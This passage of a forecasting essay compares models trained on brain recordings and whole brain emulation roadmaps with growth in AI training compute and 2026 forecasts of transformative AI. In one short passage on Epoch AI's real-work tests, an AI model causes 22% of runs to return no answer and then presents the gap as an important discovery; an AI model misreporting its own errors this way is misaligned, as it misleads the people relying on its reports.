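*v* = *n* × (1 − *k*/*d*) × *s*² / (*n* × *m*²/(*d* − *k*) + *δ*)

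Here *v* is the value of the brain data, measured in task examples, and *n* is the number of brain samples. The input has *d* dimensions, and the recorded brain activity responds to *k* of them. The noise in the task examples is *s*², *m* measures how much of the task the recorded activity misses, and *δ* reflects how hard it is to learn from the recordings.

The value grows in proportion to *n* when *n* is small. As *n* gets large, it cancels out and the value levels off at *s*²(*d* − *k*)²/(*d* × *m*²), after which more recordings of the same kind add almost nothing. Better-targeted recordings would still help, because halving *m* quadruples the maximum value. In this model, the benefit comes from learning which features of the input the brain ignores.

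For a model of a person, the task examples would be that person's own answers and decisions, so brain data would be most useful for judgments that people rarely make or can't explain. Lewis and colleagues conclude that brain data is worth collecting only as a small supplement, and only if it is cheap enough. In their fMRI simulation, it stopped being worthwhile once a brain sample cost about 20 times as much as a task example, even though they chose assumptions that favoured brain data.

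Their model is linear, unlike brains or language models, so these numbers may not hold in practice. But if the overall pattern does hold, the growth of neural recording would matter little for this approach, because a small dataset that laboratories can already collect would provide most of the benefit.

### What the data leaves out

The main objection to an adjusted language model is that it is likely to invent memories that its training data omits, as the diary example illustrates. Adding more behaviour doesn't remove the problem. At 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day, 30 years of a person's behaviour comes to about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. By Schons's figures, a model of all 86 billion neurons would have at least 8.6 trillion parameters, more than a thousand for every bit of that behaviour.

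Brain recordings only partly solve this. If a person doesn't recall a memory during the recording, the associated activity won't occur. Even if the person does recall it, electrodes will miss the activity unless they are in the right place. The connections between neurons probably store the memory whether or not it is recalled, which is one reason whole brain emulation relies on maps of preserved tissue.

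A useful model may not need anyone's personal memories. The human qualities that Mineault and colleagues hope AI could share include cooperation, an understanding of other people's minds, and the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations. None of these depends on a particular childhood memory. Schons expects even the first full emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A language model also already contains much knowledge about people, so the personal data only has to capture how one individual differs from others.

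This is a good answer to the problem of missing memories, but the model, like the diary model, could still fail in situations unlike those it was trained on. That matters for safety because people would want to rely on the model in situations no one has faced before. General knowledge about people helps only if the model applies it as the person would.

A fair test would therefore compare three versions of the same language model: one trained only on a person's words and actions, one also trained on their brain recordings, and one trained on the same words and actions with scrambled recordings. The scrambled version is necessary because Lewis and colleagues found that even irrelevant brain data can improve a model slightly by reducing how much it fits noise. All three would then predict the person's decisions in kinds of situation missing from the training data. The version with real recordings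 would have to outperform both others, and its improvement would have to be larger than the researchers could have achieved by spending the same money on asking the person more questions.

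## Dates given by whole brain emulation roadmaps

Most published dates for a human-derived model concern whole brain emulation, which takes its data mainly from preserved tissue and so needs less recording from living people. Forecasters guess when three things will be ready: a scan of an entire brain, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, and a computer that can run it. Much of their disagreement is about which will take longest.

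### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which followed a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007, sorts possible brain models into eleven levels of detail. A level 1 model represents the brain as a set of modules that process information, while a level 11 model tracks quantum interactions between molecules. Very detailed models need far more computing power than coarse ones, but their builders don't need to understand as much about what each part of the brain does.

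Emulation is possible only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*, meaning that above some level of detail, its behaviour no longer depends on exactly what happens below that level. Computers have this property, which is why software can imitate a chip by tracking its ones and zeros and ignoring the electric currents. Turbulent water lacks it because small eddies change the large ones. In 2008 nobody knew at which level the brain's behaviour separates, or whether it does, and Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary level of detail as an open question in 2025.

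In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected an emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power for each level by multiplying the number of parts, the operations needed to update each part, and the updates per second. At level 5, for example, 10<sup>15</sup> small compartments of neurons, each needing 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, require 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second.

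They turned these figures into dates by asking when $1 million would buy such a computer. A dollar would buy ten times as much computing power every 3.7 years on the price trend for supercomputers, or every 6.4 years on the trend for ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Affordable on supercomputer trend | Affordable on ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
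| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Spikes and the state of each connection | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10<sup>27</sup> | 2052 | 2100 |
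| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 10<sup>30</sup> | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111 | 2201 |

The level 4 figure is too low by a factor of ten. Its inputs are 10<sup>15</sup> connections, 10 operations and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10<sup>19</sup>. Correcting the figure moves the dates to about 2023 and 2048.

A project with $1 billion could afford each level 11 years sooner on the supercomputer trend and 19 years sooner on the other, slower trend. Even on the slower trend, it could afford level 5 in 2049, which fits Sandberg and Bostrom's rough conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. They expected emulations of simple mammals one to two decades earlier.

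The slower trend, for ordinary computers, has proved more accurate. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, and about 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $600 million. For a machine of that power in 2026, the ordinary computer trend predicts a price of about $3 billion, and the supercomputer trend predicts about $130,000.

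The years in the table are lower limits, because they assume that the scan and the neuroscience are finished. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no dates for either. Computers have a huge commercial market and a long price record, but few people were working on automated brain scanning, so its progress was hard to extrapolate. Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless expected shortages of computing power and of money for scanning facilities to be the most likely causes of delay.

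Schons now thinks the main obstacle is a lack of biological data for setting the model's parameters. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons of the human brain on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120 of natural speed. But they had no wiring diagram, so they guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain. They also gave each neuron about 600 connections, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

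### The 2014 Monte Carlo model

Six years after the roadmap, Sandberg put the scan and the neuroscience into a forecast as well. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and counts how often each result occurs. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran 100,000 scenarios, each in these steps:

1. Choose the level of detail the emulation needs, usually around level 5 and typically within one level of it. This sets the computing power required.
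2. Choose a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with small budgets as likely as large ones on a logarithmic scale.
3. Choose a future path for the price of computing by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of past prices. The hardware condition is met when the budget buys enough power.
4. Choose a year within the next 30 in which large-scale work on scanning begins, and then how long it takes. The average is about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10.
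5. Choose how long the neuroscience takes from the same starting year, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Take the latest of the three dates as the year the first emulation arrives.

Requiring all the conditions to be met makes the forecast later than it would be for any single condition. If three independent conditions each had an even chance of being met by 2050, the chance that all three were met would be one in eight. The effect is weaker in Sandberg's model because scanning and neuroscience start together, which partly links the conditions.

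In the scenarios where emulation arrives, the median date is 2064. A quarter of those dates fall before 2053, including 2.4% before 2040, and a quarter fall after 2080. Hardware is the last condition to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Scanning rarely comes last because the assumptions about it are optimistic. If the work is equally likely to start at any time in the 30 years, the average scan is finished by about 2041.

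The median date of 2064 leaves out the 20% of scenarios in which computers never become powerful enough. Including them lowers the chance of an emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%. Sandberg also assumed that the neuroscience can be solved, because he saw no way to estimate the chance that it can't.

He ran the model with other assumptions about hardware, and the results changed considerably.

| Assumption about computing prices | Earliest quarter before | Median | Latest quarter after | Scenarios where hardware is never enough |
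|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee's price data, levelling off | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| Nordhaus's price data, levelling off | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential improvement | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

The second row has an earlier median than the first but is more pessimistic overall, since about half of its scenarios never produce an emulation. Its dates come from an early version of the paper. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected to that version because it assumed that computing costs would soon reach a floor. The third row removes the floor, but its median is about 50 years later than the second row's because it fits a steady exponential to the whole price record, which misses the faster improvement after 2000.

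The price data are the only historical evidence in the model. Sandberg chose the distributions for the level of detail, the budget, the starting date and both durations himself, and calls them his "own guesses". The percentages depend on those guesses, so they may be less accurate than their precision suggests.

The model's $1 billion budget limit is out of date, because AI companies now build data centres that cost many times that much. Schons expects one large data centre to be enough for a human-scale simulation. Relaxing the hardware condition should move the model's dates earlier, but only in the 56% of scenarios where hardware was the last condition to be met, and only until scanning or neuroscience becomes the obstacle. Sandberg notes that faster hardware growth also makes the forecast less certain, because the forecast then depends more on the conditions that are hardest to predict.

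The size of this shift depends on how detailed the emulation is. Schons's 20,000 GPUs are enough for simple neurons at level 4. Level 5, near the middle of Sandberg's range, requires 1,000 times as much computing power, or about 20 million such GPUs, and level 6 requires a million times as much. AI spending has provided enough hardware for the coarser emulations but not for the detailed ones.

Cheap hardware also weakens one safety argument for emulation, that the work would give the world advance warning. If hardware is the last requirement met, Sandberg expects years of working animal emulations before anyone can afford a human one. If neuroscience is the last, a breakthrough may come suddenly after decades of apparent failure, with enough spare computing power to run many copies at once. In some of the model's scenarios, $1 million would run billions of copies.

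### Forecasts at the 2023 workshop

The boldest forecast came from Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company. The organizers' summary of his talk at the 2023 workshop says he discussed uploading a human brain within five years, or by May 2028. He proposed that transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, could learn the brain's structure much as they had learned language. According to the Foresight Institute report, he thought every synapse in a human brain could be scanned within a year for less than $100 million.

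Other estimates from the same year make this very hard to believe. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping the wiring of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five of those years, and the imaging alone would cost $200 million to $300 million. A human brain has about 2,900 times the volume of a mouse brain. At the same rate per microscope, imaging it in five years would take about 57,000 microscopes and produce 1.4 million petabytes of data.

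McIntyre may have had a much faster method in mind. Logan Collins, another speaker, suggested enlarging brain tissue fourfold and imaging it with X-rays from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. He estimated that a single X-ray beam could cover a whole human brain in about a year. But each point in the image would be 300 nanometres wide, or 75 nanometres in the original tissue, which is wider than the thinnest nerve fibres (50 nanometres or less). Collins acknowledged that tracing the fibres might require finer images and more time.

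Some participants expected a much longer wait. Hanson suggested that an age of emulations could begin in the next century. A group that wanted to include glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, in its models expected a complete version to take 50 years. These dates came from short talks and group exercises, so they show how widely the participants' views differed but are weak evidence for which view is right.

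### Schons's dates and costs

Schons gives more recent and more carefully argued dates in a 2026 essay. He led the project that produced the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and the essay draws on that report and on discussions with more than 50 researchers.

| Brain | First convincing emulation | Cost | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 2029 to 2034 | About $100 million | – |
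| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten years later, at ten times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 years later, at ten times the cost |

He calls these estimates optimistic. The mouse and human dates also assume that the fly or fish emulation succeeds first. With the extra 20 to 50 years, the human date could fall between the late 2040s and the late 2090s. His central estimate is earlier than the dates in three quarters of the successful scenarios in Sandberg's main run.

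Connectome costs, which laboratories have recorded for decades, are a useful check on these dates. The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Recent connectomes of small animals cost about $100 per neuron, so the cost per neuron has halved about every 5.3 years.

The most expensive step in mapping a brain is proofreading, in which people correct the mistakes software makes when it traces cells through millions of images. Proofreading a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, and each can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take about 1.4 million years of full-time work.

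Schons estimates that proofreading costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, or $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. The Wellcome Trust's estimate is lower, at $100 to $300 per neuron, or $7 billion to $21 billion in total. Both estimates are far too high for a mouse project costing $1 billion.

New methods could greatly lower the costs of brain mapping. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research, checks whether a traced cell looks like a real neuron and reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a polymer so that cheaper light microscopes can show details that once required an electron microscope. The non-profit E11 Bio labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes neighbouring cells easier to tell apart.

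An 80-fold saving would lower the Wellcome Trust's proofreading estimate to $90–260 million. Adding imaging at its original price would bring the total to $290–560 million. Schons mentions $100 million near the start of his essay and "the low hundreds of millions" later. The later figure fits this calculation better, since $100 million would also require cheaper imaging.

His figures for humans are harder to reconcile. He estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome but only tens of billions for the first human emulation, even though an emulation would need a connectome and much else. The connectome estimate assumes today's prices for microscopes and data storage. He may expect those prices to fall by the 2040s, but he doesn't say so.

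A $30 billion project that spent its whole budget on proofreading could pay $0.35 per neuron. At the historical pace, the price would not fall from $1,000 to that level until about 2087, after halving 11.5 times. If PATHFINDER's full saving applies to whole mammalian brains, the starting price drops to $12.50 and the date moves to about 2053. Schons's date of the late 2040s would then require the price to halve every four years, which is only somewhat faster than in the past.

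Laboratories would also have to scan much larger volumes. A programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. A human brain is about 86,000 times that volume, or 16.4 doublings. Scanning a whole human brain by 2047 would require the largest scanned volume to double every 14 months from 2028.

### From preserved tissue to a working model

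Schons relies on preserved tissue because he expects that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain infeasible, while the same basic mapping procedure works for most species. Researchers would then have to infer each neuron's behavior from the map.

Researchers could learn the rules for predicting activity from wiring by studying both in small animals. One such project has recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish as it behaved and then scanned the same fish's brain under an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons calls this kind of prediction speculative and thinks that finding out what data it would require for a mammal will take a series of larger studies, each probably costing tens of millions of dollars.

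The worm is a counterexample, because researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986 and still don't have a working emulation. Schons answers that the worm is unusually hard to record while it moves, so the failure to emulate it is weak evidence about larger animals. But mouse and human models would also lack complete recordings. If the wiring isn't enough for a worm with about 300 neurons, researchers need a reason to expect that wiring plus molecular labels will be enough for a mammal.

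Barry Bentley gave one reason for doubt at the 2023 workshop. Recordings from worms show many pairs of neurons whose activity rises and falls together, but synapses connect only about 1% of those pairs. Some of the others may respond to a shared input or communicate through intermediate neurons. Bentley argued that chemical signals released outside synapses also matter, and a wiring diagram doesn't show those signals. Molecular labels might show them if researchers knew which molecules to label.

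Even if the wiring of a human emulation came from one person, the information about how its neurons behave would come from many brains, and possibly from other species. Schons's dates are therefore for a generic emulation, not one that keeps a particular person's memories and personality.

Sandberg and Bostrom treated "species generic" and "individual" emulation as separate achievements. A species generic emulation behaves and learns like a typical human, while an individual one must resemble the original brain more than any other and retain most of its memories and skills. They suggested training an animal before scanning it and then checking whether the emulation still responds as trained.

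This matters for the safety argument because people trust individuals based on what they have done, and a generic emulation has no such record. It might still have ordinary human motives, which was one of Bostrom's reasons for preferring emulation, but its developers would have to find out what kind of person they had made.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of brain emulation have a poor record. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, told a TED audience that if the project succeeded, he would send a hologram of an emulated brain to speak to them in ten years. No such emulation existed in 2019. By then his work had grown into the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme that cost about a billion euros and involved more than 100 institutions.

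*The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) reviews how the Human Brain Project and others fared after their planners described their goals in a 2014 book. The Human Brain Project aimed to simulate rodent and human brains on a large scale. Neuroscientists protested in open letters, Markram lost the leadership in 2015, and the project turned partly to building databases and software. Reviewers of a recent paper from the collaboration called its results solid, but thought a much smaller part of the model would probably have produced them.

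Mineault blames poor management, Markram's promises, and the decision to concentrate on computation. The simulations needed cellular details that nobody had measured, often because the tools didn't exist, and the project never planned to measure them. The Fudan simulation had the same weakness a decade later.

Projects that collected data did much better. The Allen Institute in Seattle planned to catalogue neuron types, their connections and the responses of neurons in sensory areas to many stimuli, and it has since published the datasets it proposed. Mineault concludes that detailed roadmaps backed by a budget and an organization generally reach their goals.

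By this standard, Schons's plan is better designed than Markram's, because it would spend most of its money on measurement. But it doesn't have a budget of that size yet, and only its mapping steps resemble the work at which the Allen Institute succeeded. Nobody has turned a map into a validated emulation of any animal, so that step has no past rate of progress to extrapolate from.

The roadmap forecasts themselves are mostly too recent to judge.

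| Forecast | Made | Expected date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markram: hologram of an emulated brain, if Blue Brain succeeded | 2009 | 2019 | Did not happen |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation | 2008 | Immediately | Partial models only |
| Sandberg: human emulation | 2014 | 2064 (median) | Open |
| McIntyre: human emulation | 2023 | 2028 | No complete mouse connectome yet |
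| Schons: human emulation | 2026 | Late 2040s | Open |

### The fruit fly models of 2026

The fruit fly is the best current test of whether a brain map can become a working model. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulation of 139,255 fly neurons and about 50 million synapses connected to a virtual body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the virtual fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, and that none of these movements are recordings of a real fly.

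Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when the charge passes a threshold. This is one of the simplest kinds of level 4 model. The connections never change, so the simulated fly can't learn or form memories. Nexithon Technologies also says the fly's behaviour is 91% accurate, but that figure means little unless we know which behaviours the company compared and how.

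A larger map followed on 3 September. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that researchers at Janelia, the University of Cambridge and Google spent ten years mapping the 166,700 neurons in a male fly's central nervous system. The map includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord as well as its brain, so researchers can trace signals from the senses to the nerves that control movement. Proofreading took 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron, which is close to Schons's figure for flies.

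Within two days, a graduate student at Georgia Tech had used the map and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a virtual fly that moves around in the game *Minecraft*. Other programmers connected the simulated nervous system to *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. So once a map exists, one person can run a simple simulation of it with very few resources.

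Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find for these demonstrations and writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "We have not uploaded flies". Most of the programs don't show a complete loop in which the fly senses something, its simulated neurons respond and the response moves its body. The creator of a fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* acknowledged that it had been trained too heavily on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

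The 2008 roadmap has a stricter standard for an invertebrate emulation, which must learn and behave appropriately. To meet it, researchers would need rules for how a fly's connections change with experience, and recordings to check the model against. Schons allows until 2034 for a well-validated model of a fly or fish. If that date slips, his mouse and human dates slip too, because both depend on the smaller model working first.

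## Training compute, forecasts of transformative AI, and the gap between the curves

Whether any of these dates is early enough depends on how quickly conventional AI advances. Developers have improved it largely by training each generation of models with more compute, and compute has grown far faster than neural recording.

### How fast training compute grows

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI* by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI (updated 5 November 2026). Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. Even at the slow end of that range, training compute doubles about three times as often as calcium imaging in its steepest published fit, and ten times as often as electrode recording.

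Training compute grows because developers run more chips at once, train for longer and buy better chips. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as it did a year earlier. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured rate, so most of the increase comes from higher spending.

The largest training run on record is that of xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. There have probably been larger runs by now, but companies have disclosed little about their models since early 2025. If the trend has continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 use about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

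The hardware for a run that size exists. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip that performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Running at 40% of top speed for 100 days, it would do:

1.5 million × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds = 5.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP

### Why the growth may slow

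Chip supply grows more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year (doubling every nine months), down from about sixfold in 2023.

The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The developers' share can't keep growing forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would rise from 20% to 40% in two and a half years and to about 80% within five.

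After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole supply. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending on chips and data centres from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically.

Individual sites already show a similar limit. Meta's Hyperion data centre should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about 2.5 times that of Colossus 2 fourteen months earlier. For training compute to keep growing fivefold a year, training runs would have to last longer or spread over several sites. If the trend continued, a training run would use about 3.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP by the end of 2030. Completing it in 100 days would take a billion H100s, fifty times the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's trends page nevertheless describes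 the current growth as likely to continue through 2030.

A slowdown of this kind would make little difference to the comparison with neural recording. If growth fell from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year at the start of 2029, the largest training run at the end of 2030 would be a quarter of the size it would have been without the slowdown. If spending stopped rising, the compute that a fixed budget buys would still double every 1.7 years as chips improved, about as fast as calcium imaging has ever grown.

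The compute trend alone doesn't give a date for transformative AI, because nobody knows how much training that would take. Forecasters therefore look at what models can do and how fast they improve. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score, which has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. The rate for models without this ability was 6 points a year.

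### The November 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group's 10 November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), considers two milestones. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists once a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, which makes it the closer match to transformative AI.

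They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow things down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI that dominates top experts will arrive before 2028. Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

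Lifland and colleagues say the biggest reason for their change was an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

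From this, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Assigning AI 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives this number, since 2<sup>0.8</sup> is 1.74. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

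- Extending the recent improvement in *research taste*, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the August model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027. Also requiring a smaller speed-up in May 2026 makes the date later.

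The close agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on evidence about one company. The February 2027 date is also weak because it comes from the very few model runs that match the observed speed-up, and the model had just made a bad prediction. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary and say they published quickly because of the urgency.

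Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of what METR found most informative before publication. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, METR measured growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure was only 1.4 when models from all developers were included. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or competitors may tune their models more closely to the tests. If 1.4 is right and AI accounts for the same share of the acceleration, AI speeds up progress 1.3-fold, not 1.7-fold.

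The group's dates have also moved a lot. An earlier version of its model, reported by The Independent, predicted superintelligence in 2034. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, then moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The next revision, less than three months later, was far larger. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but a forecast that can move by years on a single report could also move back.

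### Evidence for later dates

The most systematic survey of longer forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which questioned a panel a few months earlier, in April and May. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

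The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances for each date by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

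| Forecast | Made in 2026 | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI better than the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Panel of superforecasters | April–May | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 (median) |
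| Panel of AI experts | April–May | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 (median) |

Some of the difference comes from using different milestones. An AI could transform research inside one company before it is cheap and reliable enough for every office occupation. The panel also appears to have underestimated the speed of progress. The experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

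In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

Tests on real work provide better grounds for caution. Since autumn, Epoch AI has given leading models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing charts, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too short an output limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented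 the missing answers as an important discovery about the models.

Hong and colleagues treat 65% as a failure because a manager would have rejected or returned every one of these tasks. The score also does not mean that automation is 65% complete, since the models may have met the easiest criteria first. In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task.

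AI agents can complete only a small share of freelance projects, but that share is growing fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a paid project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, at least as well as a professional did. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

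These results are evidence against the idea that AI can already do most intellectual work, but they don't rule out 2028. Epoch AI dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Lifland and colleagues' forecast also depends mainly on AI research, which has more of the clearly defined coding problems that models handle best. But a superhuman researcher would also need good judgment in open-ended work, where models are still weak.

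AI that can do most knowledge jobs might not immediately be superhuman. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that is clearly smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it will be less than one year, a 50% chance that it will be less than four years, and a 25% chance that it will be more than ten.

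Recent progress makes the panel's median of 2050 look too late. The late 2020s and the 2030s both seem more likely, but the case for 2027 depends heavily on whether METR's findings at Anthropic apply more widely.

### Why extra compute would not speed up a brain-trained model

A low-fidelity brain emulation is also a machine learning model, so it needs enough data to make use of cheap compute, and there are far too few brain recordings.

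Suppose a laboratory had 10,000 hours of recordings from people, about two-thirds of the hours that Neuralink's first 12 users had logged by September 2025. Language models process text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If a similar model treated each 20 milliseconds of recording as one token, it would have 50 tokens per second:

10,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 50 = 1.8 billion tokens

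A rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, along with a language model called Chinchilla, gives the amount of compute worth spending on that much data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and they found that a model makes the best use of its compute when it has about 20 tokens per parameter. With *T* tokens, the best model therefore has *T*/20 parameters, and training it takes:

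FLOP = 6 × (*T*/20) × *T* = 0.3 × *T*<sup>2</sup>

A dataset of 1.8 billion tokens corresponds to a model with 90 million parameters and about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP of training compute, or two billionths of the compute used for Grok 4. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed would finish the training in about 40 minutes.

The result is very sensitive to the assumed token rate. If each of 1,000 recorded neurons had its own token every 20 milliseconds, there would be a thousand times as many tokens, and the rule would justify a million times as much compute. That is about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, still only a five-hundredth of Grok 4's total.

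The rule also comes from experiments with text, and recordings may contain less new information per token. Willeke and colleagues had more than 150 billion samples from mice, enough under the rule for a model with 7.5 billion parameters if each sample counts as a token, but their models nearly stopped improving above 80 million parameters. By this comparison, the rule overestimates how much compute is useful for training on brain data.

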